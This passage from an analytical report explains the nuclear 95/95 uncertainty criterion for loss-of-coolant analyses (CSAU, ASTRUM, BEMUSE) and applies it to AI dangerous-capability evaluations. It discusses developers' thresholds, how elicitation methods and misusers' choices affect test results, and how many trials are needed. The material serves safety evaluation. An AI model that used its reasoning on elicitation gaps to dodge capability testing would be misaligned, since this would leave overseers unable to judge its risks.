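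A good rule has to allow reruns, because some are necessary. Westinghouse's rupture method changed while the NRC was reviewing it, after the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research organization, had already used the original version to analyze several types of plant. The institute repeated its calculations with the approved version. According to the NRC, the new results entirely replaced the old ones and showed at the 95/95 level that the cladding would not rupture in the small and intermediate breaks analyzed. The documented reason for this rerun was a change in the method, which a reviewer can check. A reviewer can check much less when an owner submits a single successful sample and no record of earlier attempts.

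## What goes into the uncertainty analysis

The formula behind the 59 runs assumes that the analyst draws the inputs from suitable distributions and that the code turns them into realistic temperatures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one input is uncertain, the rate at which steam cools the cladding. The code gives a peak temperature of 1900°F at the standard rate, and the peak rises by 10°F for every 1 percent reduction in that rate. The analyst believes the rate could be up to 10 percent higher or lower, with every value in that range equally likely. No run can then exceed 2000°F, so the plant meets the 2200°F limit however many runs the analyst makes. But if the rate could really be up to 40 percent higher or lower, again with every value equally likely, the true 95th percentile is 2260°F, and one outcome in eight exceeds the limit.

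The analyst in this example made no statistical mistake, but the chosen range was too narrow. Most of the work in a realistic analysis therefore goes into justifying the inputs and the code. To support the 1988 rule, the NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) procedure for this work.

### The 14 steps of CSAU

CSAU has 14 steps in three elements. The first element, steps 1 to 6, establishes what the code must calculate and whether it can. The analyst specifies the accident (step 1) and the plant (step 2), because a process that dominates one accident may hardly matter in another. The analyst then lists the physical processes and ranks them by their effect on the safety limits in a phenomenon identification and ranking table (step 3). Next, the analyst chooses a "frozen" version of the code that nobody may alter during the evaluation (step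 4), assembles its documentation (step 5), and compares its abilities with the ranked list (step 6).

In the demonstration by Boyack and colleagues, a group of experts ranked the processes in a large break because quantifying the uncertainty of every one would have required too many resources. They selected a handful, including the flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, and the loss of emergency water through the break. When they compared the list with the frozen code, TRAC, they found that the code had no model for nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water, which can come out of solution as the pressure falls. The ranking depends on judgment, and a mistake in it can be hard to detect later. If the experts wrongly dismiss a process, the analyst will probably not vary it, and the final spread of temperatures will be too narrow.

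Freezing the code keeps its known errors until someone issues a new version. In its 2004 evaluation of ASTRUM, the NRC describes 11 corrections made since the previously approved version that could have affected earlier estimates of the code's accuracy. Westinghouse examined each correction and concluded that its effect was insignificant, and the NRC agreed. Without frozen versions, a reviewer could not have known which estimates to recheck.

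In the second element, steps 7 to 10, the analyst compares the code with experiments. The analyst selects the tests (step 7) and decides how to divide the plant into small volumes (step 8). The model of each experiment should use the same divisions, since an error measured with one set of divisions may not apply to another. The analyst then calculates how far the code's results differ from the measurements (step 9), separating the average error, or bias, from the scatter around it. In step 10, the analyst checks whether these errors change with facility size, as they did in the emergency water tests described at the start of this report.

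For this reason, Boyack and colleagues used tests of complete accidents in reduced-scale facilities only as supporting evidence. The NRC adds in its 1989 guide that most such facilities heat their imitation fuel rods with electricity, so their tests cannot reveal errors in calculating decay heat or the reaction between cladding and steam. The NRC also asks analysts to check quantities other than peak temperature, because two errors can cancel out when calculating the temperature in an experiment but not in a plant.

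In the third element, steps 11 to 14, the analyst combines the uncertainties. Step 11 covers uncertainty about the reactor's condition when the pipe breaks, such as the age of the fuel. The analyst then uses the plant model to find how each uncertainty affects the result (step 12), combines the effects (step 13), and states the total (step 14). For the demonstration, the group made 184 temperature calculations, changing two or three inputs at once in most of them. It then fitted formulas to the results and sampled the formulas 50,000 times.

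The procedure does not prescribe a particular statistical method. ASTRUM follows the same 14 steps but replaces the fitted formulas with 124 direct runs. The change mainly affected the last few steps, so the NRC could rely on its earlier reviews of the same code for most of the other steps.

### Choosing an input distribution

One important input is the discharge coefficient, a multiplier that corrects the code's prediction of how fast water and steam escape through the break. ASTRUM draws it from a distribution based on the Marviken tests, which measured such flows at full scale in a Swedish power station. An engineer can build such a distribution by dividing the measured flow in each test by the predicted flow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ratios average 1.05 and have a standard deviation of 0.08. The code underestimates the flow by about 5 percent on average, so the engineer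 should center the distribution on 1.05 instead of 1 and give it a spread of at least 0.08.

The analyst also has to show that the tests resemble the accident. The NRC's guide says analysts should generally not use a correlation outside the conditions in which it was developed or tested. An analyst who does must estimate the effect and include it in the uncertainty. Marviken is unusually good evidence because of its size. For many other inputs, the analyst has only small-scale tests or expert opinion.

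Boyack and colleagues found nothing in the literature to suggest a particular shape for their inputs' distributions, so they used uniform distributions, which treat all values in a range as equally likely. They argued that this choice requires the least prior knowledge. The shape affects the result. If the cooling rate in the opening example could be up to 20 percent higher or lower, the 95th percentile would be 180°F above the standard result with a uniform distribution. With a normal distribution, it would be about 165°F above if the range covered two standard deviations on each side, and about 110°F above if it covered three.

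Mendizábal Sanz points out that a uniform distribution contains much more information than a range alone. Someone who knows only that a value lies between two limits does not know that all the values between them are equally probable. The difference matters most when there are several inputs. If seven independent inputs have uniform distributions, the chance that every one falls in the worst tenth of its range is 1 in 10 million, and a sample will almost never include that combination. An analyst who knows only the ranges has no basis for calling the combination so unlikely.

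Many inputs do not vary from one accident to the next. The power level when the pipe breaks may vary, but the error in a heat-transfer correlation is fixed, though nobody knows it exactly. When an analyst draws a new error for each run, the distribution represents the experts' uncertainty about the true error. The "95 percent of outcomes" in the criterion therefore mixes real variation with degrees of belief, and its value depends on how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. Mendizábal Sanz reports that specialists disagree about whether probability should represent ignorance when information is scarce, although nuclear analysts commonly use it that way.

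### Random inputs and worst-case inputs

Even a realistic analysis fixes some conditions instead of drawing them at random. Besides the assumed equipment failure, the NRC's guide requires the analyst to consider the accident both with only the plant's own electrical power and with only outside power, and to examine a range of break sizes. Equipment settings and other starting conditions should follow the plant's operating limits. For uncertain conditions of this kind, the analyst may use either a distribution or a pessimistic value. The guide does not require the analyst to combine conditions that could not occur together, such as the uneven power of new fuel and the decay heat of old fuel.

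The 95 percent accounts for variation in the random inputs, given the values the analyst has fixed. In ASTRUM, for example, Westinghouse first runs a few calculations to see whether losing outside power makes the accident worse, then uses the worse assumption in every run. If losing power is worse, a plant that passes has at least 95 percent coverage when power is lost, and probably more when it remains available.

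Mendizábal Sanz warns that setting every input to its individually worst value may not produce the worst result, because inputs can interact. For instance, a larger break empties the reactor faster but also lowers the pressure sooner, which lets the accumulators (pressurized tanks of emergency water) start injecting earlier. The most dangerous break may therefore not be the largest, and the guide calls for analyzing enough break sizes to rule out an unexpectedly worse result at a size in between.

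ASTRUM avoids this search for the worst break by drawing the break's type and size at random, so the result depends on the probability it assigns to each type. Suppose temperatures exceed the limit in 8 percent of complete breaks and never in splits. ASTRUM gives the two types equal probability, so 4 percent of all outcomes exceed the limit and the plant meets the coverage requirement, which allows 5 percent. If complete breaks made up 70 percent of the total, 5.6 percent of outcomes would exceed the limit and the plant would not meet the requirement. Operating experience cannot show which mixture is right, because no pipe of this size has ruptured.

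The equipment failure could also be treated as random. Queral, Fernández-Cosials and colleagues (2021) did this in *Application of Expanded Event Trees combined with uncertainty analysis methodologies* for a large break in a model of a three-loop Westinghouse plant. They listed the possible combinations of working accumulators and low-pressure pump systems, estimated the probability of each, and made 100 runs for each combination they simulated. They estimated a 96.2 percent probability that all the equipment would work and a 3.8 percent probability that a single pump system would be unavailable.

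When both accumulators on the unbroken pipes worked, losing one pump system hardly changed the peak temperature. In their initial calculations, which used standard input values, the temperature exceeded the limit only when neither accumulator worked and one pump system was also lost. They estimated that this combination would occur in about 1 in 80 million large breaks. They did not simulate the total loss of pumped water, which they assumed would damage the core.

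These results suggest that the assumed equipment failure may add less caution than it appears to. In 2004, the NRC argued that 95 percent was enough partly because the analysis already assumed a failure. But if the failure barely affects the temperature, a plant that exceeds the limit in 5 percent of outcomes with one pump system missing may do so almost as often with everything working. These results come from one plant model, and others may respond differently, but an owner could check with a few extra runs.

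### Model discrepancy

Even with perfect input distributions, the code itself may be wrong. Mendizábal Sanz expresses this with an equation:

Y_true = M(X, C) + D(X)

Here M is the code, X is the set of inputs, such as the reactor's power and geometry, and C is the set of adjustable constants that engineers have fitted to data. D(X) is the model discrepancy, the difference between the true value and the calculated one. If the code gives 1800°F when the real temperature is 1900°F, the discrepancy is 100°F. The discrepancy depends on the conditions, so a code can be accurate in one experiment and inaccurate in another.

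Each run of the code produces a value of M(X, C). None of these values includes the discrepancy, so more runs cannot reveal it. Varying the constants C accounts for part of the code's imperfection, but it cannot add a process that the code leaves out.

In the CSAU demonstration, the sampled formula gave a 95th percentile of 1336°F for the second part of reflood. Boyack and colleagues then added corrections for effects that the sampling had not covered.

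| Reason for the correction | Change in peak temperature |
|---|---|
| Programming error in a heat-transfer correlation | +160°F |
| Steam that slows the rising emergency water | +106°F |
| Nitrogen dissolved in the emergency water | +18°F |
| Simplified treatment of the hottest part of the core | −14°F |
| Emergency water lost through the break | −34°F |
| Total | +236°F |

Together, the corrections brought the result to 1572°F. The correction for lost water was negative because TRAC erred in the safe direction at full scale. The two largest corrections came from defects that better programming and better models could remove. None of the 50,000 samples could have revealed either defect, because all came from formulas fitted to the faulty code.

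These corrections are called bias terms, and they can account only for known problems. Analysts find such problems mainly through validation, which compares the code with measurements. Mendizábal Sanz argues that validation should use the same statistical methods as the safety analysis, with measured values in place of the regulatory limit. But there is no random sample of 59 full-scale pipe breaks to use. The available experiments are few, their conditions were chosen deliberately, and most of the facilities are small, so an analyst still has to judge whether the code's errors in these experiments would be similar in a plant.

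The third way to deal with discrepancy is deliberate conservatism. If engineers can establish only an upper limit for the effect of some process, the NRC's guide lets them use that limit in an otherwise realistic code. The calculated temperature should then be at or above the true one. Under the guide, however, the result must not become unrealistic or leave out important processes. If comparison with larger tests shows that a code errs in the unsafe direction, the guide says the owner should improve the code.

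Some methods try to represent errors in the code's structure directly. A code may contain thousands of submodels, and engineers have often proposed several equations for the same process. *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty* (Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh, 2013) reports that GRS has varied the choice among three models of critical heat flux from run to run, weighting each by its credibility. The paper's own method does something similar, then adjusts the calculated distribution using measurements from tests of whole accidents, partly to allow for sources of error that the analyst missed. This is better than assuming that one equation is correct, but all the available equations may share a fault. Pourgol-Mohamad and colleagues also concede that quantifying model uncertainty depends mainly on expert judgment.

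### Different analysts, different bounds

The best evidence about how much these choices matter comes from BEMUSE, a program the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran from 2004 to 2010. Groups from Europe and Asia analyzed the same accidents with their own codes and assumptions. They first analyzed an experiment, so that they could compare their results with measurements, and then a full-size plant.

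*Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) compared the uncertainty bands that ten groups calculated for four quantities in test L2-5 at LOFT, a small reactor in which researchers had simulated a complete break of a main coolant pipe. Each band ran from a low tolerance limit to a high one, each with 95 percent confidence.

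| Quantity | Width of the bands | Bands that enclosed the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| First temperature peak | About 250°F to 850°F | 9 of 10 |
| Second temperature peak | About 230°F to 1080°F | 9 of 10 |
| Start of injection from the accumulators | 0.7 to 15.5 seconds | 6 of 10 |
| Time when the whole core was cool again | 10 to more than 78 seconds | 10 of 10 |

The temperature results are less impressive than they look, because the groups were reanalyzing an old test whose outcome was already public and because a wide band encloses a measurement more easily than a narrow one. The upper limits, which a regulator would compare with 2200°F, differed by up to 270°F for the first peak and 360°F for the second. A single experiment cannot show whether a method achieves 95 percent coverage, but the failures on injection time are hard to dismiss, since all four groups that failed set their upper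 limit too low.

The number of runs does not explain which groups succeeded. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, 2011) lists the number of runs and inputs for each group that used random sampling. The Swiss group PSI made 150 runs, more than any other, yet its upper limit for the second temperature peak was below the measured value. PSI's standard calculation was too low, and the group allowed very little uncertainty above it.

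Groups that varied more inputs did not always get wider bands either. For the first peak, GRS varied 49 inputs and obtained the narrowest band, while the South Korean group KINS varied 13 and obtained the widest. KINS attributed its very low lower limit to setting too high a maximum for one input, which describes how easily heat crosses the gap between the fuel pellets and the cladding.

#### A common list of inputs

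The organizers then tried to reduce this spread. The plant they had chosen, Zion in Illinois, had closed in 1998, and no documents described its uncertainties. Three of the teams therefore suggested ranges and distributions for about 20 common inputs, including the following.

| Input | Suggested range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | ±2 percent | Normal |
| Heat output after shutdown | ±8 percent | Normal |
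| Heat conduction in fuel above 2000 K (about 3140°F) | ±20 percent | Normal |
| Pressure in the containment building | ±15 percent | Uniform |
| Friction in the pipe from the accumulator | Half to twice the standard value | Log-normal |

The ±8 percent for heat output contrasts with the fixed 20 percent increase in Appendix K. The list did not specify uncertainties for the codes' physical models, such as those for heat transfer to steam, so each group had to decide how to treat them.

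Fourteen groups analyzed a large break at Zion. Before they varied any inputs, their standard calculations gave peak temperatures from 1673°F to 1927°F. The 14 uncertainty bands all overlapped only between 1738°F and 1769°F, so they could all have contained the true answer only if it lay in that 31°F range. This is a severe test, because one unusual band can shrink the overlap, and three groups had varied only the common inputs and left out model uncertainty. But every group that used random sampling had made at least 93 runs, and one had made 300, so too few runs does not explain the small overlap.

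Glaeser and colleagues still considered the methods mature enough for licensing. They argued that people with different experience will naturally obtain different results, and that the user influences the results of pessimistic codes too. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps a regulator decide which group's 95 percent to believe. Some groups had chosen ranges that were too narrow, relying on expert judgment without enough experience testing the code. The program's main advice was to improve the standard calculation and the justification of the inputs before worrying about the statistics.

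Regulators can reduce the analyst's influence by approving a complete method, with its code version, plant divisions and input ranges, as the NRC did for ASTRUM. Two engineers who apply that method to the same plant should then get similar results. Their agreement would not show that the method is accurate, because both would rely on the same choices.

#### Failed runs

Analysts also have to decide what to do with runs in which the code crashes. Some BEMUSE groups discarded them, and Reventos and colleagues use an example of 100 runs, four of which fail, to show why this is wrong. To be safe, the analyst has to assume that the four failed runs would have been the hottest of all, which makes the hottest completed run only the fifth hottest overall. A 95/95 bound based on the fifth-hottest result takes 181 runs, so 100 are not enough if the failed runs can't be repaired. An analyst who discarded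 the failures would wrongly use the second-hottest of the 96 completed runs, because a bound based on that rank takes only 93.

### Fitting input ranges to experiments

Because expert judgment had produced such different ranges, a follow-up program called PREMIUM examined whether analysts could derive them from measurements. The analyst chooses adjustable constants in the code, such as multipliers for heat transfer and friction, and finds the values or ranges that best account for the differences between calculated and measured temperatures. Sixteen organizations tried this with reflood tests.

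The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017) reports what happened when groups derived input ranges from tests in the FEBA facility and then tried them on the PERICLES facility. Most groups' bands enclosed the FEBA measurements, as expected, because the ranges came from that facility. For PERICLES, the share of measurements inside the bands was clearly lower and far from what it should have been. The agency attributes the drop to the large differences between the two facilities and their tests.

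This result matters most for the 95/95 criterion, because a safety analysis also has to extrapolate from experiments to different conditions. The experiments at both facilities covered only reflood, while a plant analysis has to cover the whole accident in a much larger system. An input range that fits one set of experiments well may therefore be too narrow for the plant, and there are no plant measurements that would reveal the problem.

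Some groups also recalibrated their code, shifting its standard predictions to match FEBA before estimating the remaining uncertainty. A few of them obtained ranges smaller than the measurement accuracy, which is physically unrealistic. Groups that compared both approaches predicted PERICLES better without recalibration, probably because engineers had developed the original codes using data from many experiments, and fitting them closely to one facility lost some of that breadth.

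The results depended more on the method for deriving the ranges than on the reactor code. Groups that used the same method and the same code version still got significantly different bands. The program ended without clear guidelines for choosing the experiments to use, the measurements to match or the constants to adjust.

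## What an AI capability evaluation would have to bound

Writers on AI safety already compare their field with nuclear power, mostly to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Buhl and colleagues explicitly adopt the method because of its record in other industries, and Clymer and colleagues, who count six British industries that use it, give the same reason in their proposal. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw on nuclear liability rules to propose how AI developers should document their safety work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety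 cases a goal to build towards, but acknowledged that they are difficult to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

A safety case is a whole argument, while the 95/95 criterion tests one piece of evidence within it. The term-by-term translation below is an inference from the reactor rules and the developers' policies, and does not come from any of these works. It depends on five premises:

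1. Some measurable quantity tracks the danger.
2. Someone has fixed a limit on that quantity before the tests.
3. The possible outcomes have a distribution that the tester can define.
4. The tests are random draws from that distribution.
5. The test results indicate what would happen in reality.

Reactor analysts need the same premises, and the BEMUSE groups' disagreements show that even they have trouble with the distribution.

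### The quantity to measure

The simplest quantity to bound is the success rate on a set of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models in 2025 completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50 percent of the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Newer models do far better, but an average like this doesn't show how success varies between tasks. A model that always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest scores 50 percent, and so does a model that completes each task half the time.

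A success rate also differs from a peak temperature because it can't be measured from a single attempt, which only succeeds or fails. The natural translation is therefore the pass-or-fail form of the criterion, with a success by the model counting as a failure of the safety claim. The model would pass if the tester showed, with 95 percent confidence, that it succeeds in at most 5 percent of attempts. The 5 percent is then the limit itself, rather than a tolerance on top of a separate limit like 2200°F, so someone has to decide whether a 5 percent success rate is acceptable for that task.

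Measuring capability by task length gives a result in units of time, which is easier to compare with a limit. Evaluators record how long each task takes a skilled person, fit a curve relating this time to the model's success rate, and usually report the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depends heavily on the choice of 50 percent. If a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, and each doubling of length halves its odds of success, it has a 5 percent chance on 76-hour tasks, which are 19 times as long. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the 76-hour figure than the four-hour one.

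The help a model gives a novice is closest to the harm that worries developers, at least for biological weapons. To measure it, a tester can give some novices the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless substitute task. If 4 of 20 succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, the estimated improvement is 10 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent upper confidence limit of 28 points. However, this limit applies to the average improvement, and an average was misleading in the uranium wells example. The model might help most novices very little and a few enormously. The trial cannot show how improvement varies between people, because nobody does the task for the first time both with and without the model. A 95/95 bound on individual improvement would therefore need further assumptions.

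No single number captures danger. The NRC limits several quantities, not just peak cladding temperature, and an AI tester could likewise require a model to stay within several limits at once. But experiments connect hot, oxidized cladding to brittle fuel, and the connection between a test score and a real attack is usually much weaker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly acknowledges this problem. It requires any capability that OpenAI formally tracks to be measurable, and it lists separately the capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously or that do no direct harm by themselves.

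### Thresholds in words and in numbers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies and gives capability thresholds as the first element those policies share. The table paraphrases some of the thresholds in the current policies of the three best-known developers: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1; and version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document by August.

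| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Replacing all its researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of 5, or doubling the rate of AI progress |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
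| Google | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

The weapons thresholds contain no number that a test result could exceed, so two testers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the help was "significant" or "meaningful".

For automated research, Google's threshold also gives no number. Anthropic's and OpenAI's do, but the numbers describe costs and the pace of progress instead of a model's score on a test. Anthropic explains that if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective resources, doubling the rate of progress would mean about an 81-fold increase. Someone must then judge whether automation plausibly caused the increase. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*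 (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Although the threshold was numerical, Anthropic's cautious decision that it had been met rested on a forecast.

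OpenAI and Google also set lower-level thresholds that are more like acceptance limits. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. If a model stays below them, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability, although the group can also weigh other evidence or ask for more. A reader cannot check the limit from the framework alone because it does not discuss the details of the evaluations, an omission that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes. Google uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may revise the threshold, whereas a reactor owner cannot change the 2200°F limit when a calculation reaches it.

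#### The case against fixed numbers

The main argument against fixing limits in advance comes from Anthropic, which writes that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument, but admits that developers may differ widely about what counts as a good one. Its original policy was more rigid. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version tied defined capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time.

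Limits also go out of date. Anthropic (2026) says it revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 to fit the threat better. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says clear cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set, because defenders patch old weaknesses, new ones appear, and skills that are advanced today may become common practice.

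These are good reasons not to make a number permanent, but the 95/95 criterion requires only that the limit not depend on the results compared against it. A developer could publish a dated limit for each test before testing a model, and change the limits before testing the next one. The limits might still be badly chosen, but other people could see and dispute them.

AI developers already describe the burden of proof in terms close to the reactor rule. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. By September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The August announcement treated the absence of proof as a reason for concern, as a nuclear regulator would, but "cannot rule out" has no stated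 confidence level. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Ninety-five percent of what?

In a reactor analysis, the 95 percent refers to combinations of uncertain inputs in one postulated accident. In an AI evaluation, it could refer to at least four things that vary: the random seed, the task, the elicitation method, and the person using the model. The seed matters because a model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The meaning of the tester's claim depends on which of these the 95 percent covers.

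| What varies between tests | What stays fixed | What a 95/95 result would mean, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Task, method, user | At most 5 percent of attempts at this task, made in this way, succeed |
| Task | Method, user, attempts per task | The model fails at least 95 percent of the tasks in the collection |
| Elicitation method | Task, user, attempts per method | At least 95 percent of methods fail to draw out the ability |
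| User | Task, time allowed | At least 95 percent of users cannot get the model to do the task |

Combining several of these in one percentage can hide the difference between a harmless model and a dangerous one. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and each requires breaking into a different computer system. One model has a 4 percent chance of success on every task. Another always succeeds on four tasks and always fails on the other 96. If a tester picks tasks and seeds at random, both models succeed in 4 percent of attempts, which is within the 5 percent allowance.

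An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts on one system would succeed about 87 percent of the time with the first model, whichever system they chose. With the second, the attacker would fail every time on 96 of the systems and succeed every time on the other four. A criterion more informative than the average would separate the two sources of variation, for example by requiring that at least 95 percent of tasks each have a success rate below 1 percent. The second model would meet this requirement, but the first would not, because its success rate is above 1 percent on every task.

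The second model still passes, even though four systems are exposed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the missing 5 percent contains, which the percentage doesn't show. If the four systems run on software that most hospitals use, they should have had more weight in the collection or a test of their own.

A percentage of users would be a particularly misleading measure, because most people never try to build a weapon or attack a network. A developer could truthfully report that 95 percent of users get no dangerous help from a model that gives excellent help to everyone who asks for it. Among a million users, the remaining 5 percent is 50,000 people. Just as a nuclear analyst assumes that the pipe has broken before calculating anything, someone evaluating misuse would assume that a person is trying to cause harm and specify that person's skill and resources.

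#### Whether a distribution exists

Even then, there may be no usable distribution to sample from. Nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks from which to draw 59, and attackers' habits change once a new model is available. This problem is serious, but reactor analysts face a milder version of it, since many of their input distributions also express limited knowledge rather than observed frequencies.

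An AI tester can likewise define a population by writing a description of the tasks and a rule for drawing them. The result then applies only to that population. This works almost perfectly for random seeds, since the tester runs the program that generates them. It can work for tasks if experts agree that the collection represents the threat. It does not work for elicitation methods, even when the list of methods is complete.

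### A misuser chooses the method

Suppose a developer identifies 100 methods someone might use to get a model to break into a network, including different prompts, software tools and forms of extra training. The model never succeeds with 97 of them and succeeds 60 percent of the time with the other three. The developer tests all 100 so thoroughly that no sampling uncertainty remains. Because more than 95 percent of the methods never work, the model meets a 95/95 criterion defined over methods, even though someone who knows one of the other three will succeed in most attempts.

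More tests cannot correct this, because the developer's numbers are all accurate. The mistake is treating the method as random. When Westinghouse drew the size of the pipe break at random in ASTRUM, it could argue that no one chooses the size to make the fuel as hot as possible. But people who want to misuse a model look for the method that works best, and they can learn it from one another.

When many people try to misuse a model, at least one is likely to find a good method, even though real misusers are often careless or badly informed. If 200 people each picked one of the 100 methods at random, the chance that at least one would pick a good method would be about 99.8 percent. Assuming the best method sometimes exaggerates the danger from an individual, but for a harm that needs only one success, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen, the best available method matters even if nobody searches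 for it.

Developers already accept much of this reasoning. OpenAI writes that its tests should approximate the high end of what misusers could get out of a model, using the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Google notes that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and therefore calls for conservative evaluations. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses an earlier version of OpenAI's policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no tester will elicit everything that the internet will after release, so thresholds have to allow for the difference.

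Extra training and human expertise can change evaluation results quickly. Slater, a security executive, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that with both, his company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

Google makes a sensible exception for AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than its own staff to use its models for this purpose, so it may judge this capability partly by how much its own research has sped up. Here the developer is probably already using something close to the best method.

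#### A rule for each variable

The remedy is to ask who or what decides each variable. If chance decides it, the tester can draw it at random and apply a probability. If an adversary decides it, the tester should use the value most favorable to the adversary, much as reactor analysts assume the worst equipment failure. This rule is an inference from the reactor practice, but it follows directly from the example of the 100 methods. With M as the list of methods available to a specified kind of misuser, the criterion becomes:

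Conf{ max over m in M of Pr(success | m) ≤ p } ≥ 0.95

The inner probability is now taken over random seeds, and also over tasks if the misuser does not choose them. The limit p is the highest acceptable success rate. The developer has to meet it for the most successful method on the list, so 97 harmless methods can no longer offset three dangerous ones.

If each method gets its own test at 95 percent confidence and the model must pass them all, the developer does not need to make the tests stricter as the list grows. A model that exceeds p under some method can pass only if the test of that method fails to detect it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. However, each method needs a separate sample. The developer could reduce the sampling by comparing the methods in a small pilot, then drawing a fresh sample using only the strongest, much as ASTRUM handles the loss of outside power.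 But the pilot may identify the wrong method as the strongest, and the final confidence level would not account for that risk.

Some variables can be treated either as random or as chosen by the attacker. An attacker who wants to steal from one particular bank cannot switch to an easier one, so a tester could treat the bank as a random draw from a population of banks. If any bank will do, the attacker will choose the weakest, and the tester should look for the weakest too. The attacker also chooses the number of attempts, within the limits of time and money. If the attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the tester should bound the probability that at least one succeeds. Keeping that probability below 5 percent requires a success rate of at most about 0.1 percent per attempt.

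If applied carelessly, the rule could demand absurd combinations, such as a novice with a government's budget and an expert's knowledge. The NRC's guide avoids the equivalent problem by not requiring conditions that could not occur together. Most of the published thresholds avoid it by specifying the kind of person they cover. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The tester should then look for the best method this team could realistically use, which may be very different from the best one available to a novice.

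The list M will still be incomplete, because nobody can search every possible way of using a model as an analyst can search the whole range of break sizes, from zero to a complete rupture. A developer could limit the list by cost, for example to methods that a team could develop for $100,000, and leave a margin for those its testers missed. Choosing the size of the margin is hard. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer for further model scaling mentioned in its earlier policy. Its techniques could not yet predict such buffers with confidence.

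### Random draws and realistic conditions

The tests must also be drawn from the defined population. This is trivial in reactor analysis, where a computer draws the inputs directly from the stated distributions. AI testers often use tasks chosen because they are available and easy to score. If those tasks are also easier or harder than the rest of the population, the confidence level no longer applies, however many tasks there are. The remedy is practical but expensive. Testers would build a large pool of tasks, keep it private, and draw from it at random after the developer has finished the model.

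The last premise, that the test represents real conditions, is in one respect easier to defend for AI than for reactors, because an AI tester can run the actual model while a nuclear analyst must simulate the reactor. But everything around the model is artificial, including the target network, its defenders, the laboratory and the novice. One practitioner told Axios that "we are very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

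A tester can respond by making the test easier than reality, for example by removing the defenders or giving the model information that an attacker would have to discover. If the model still fails, the result is more convincing than a failure under realistic conditions. But the same test may leave out something that would help a real attacker, such as weeks of extra time or a skilled human partner. The tester then can't tell whether the test overstates or understates the model's capability, a problem that also arose with TRAC's predictions for emergency water.

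## How many tests it takes to rule out a capability

The tester first defines what counts as an attempt and sets the highest acceptable success rate, p. By the same formula that gives 59 reactor runs, the tester then needs enough independent attempts, N, that (1 − p)^N is at most 5 percent. If the model fails them all, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is at most p.

| Highest acceptable success rate | Failures needed, with no success |
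|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The published thresholds do not give a value for p. For example, OpenAI says a model reaches its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. A model that succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts can do this, as can one that succeeds once in 20. The right rate depends on how many attempts a misuser could make and how much harm one success would do.

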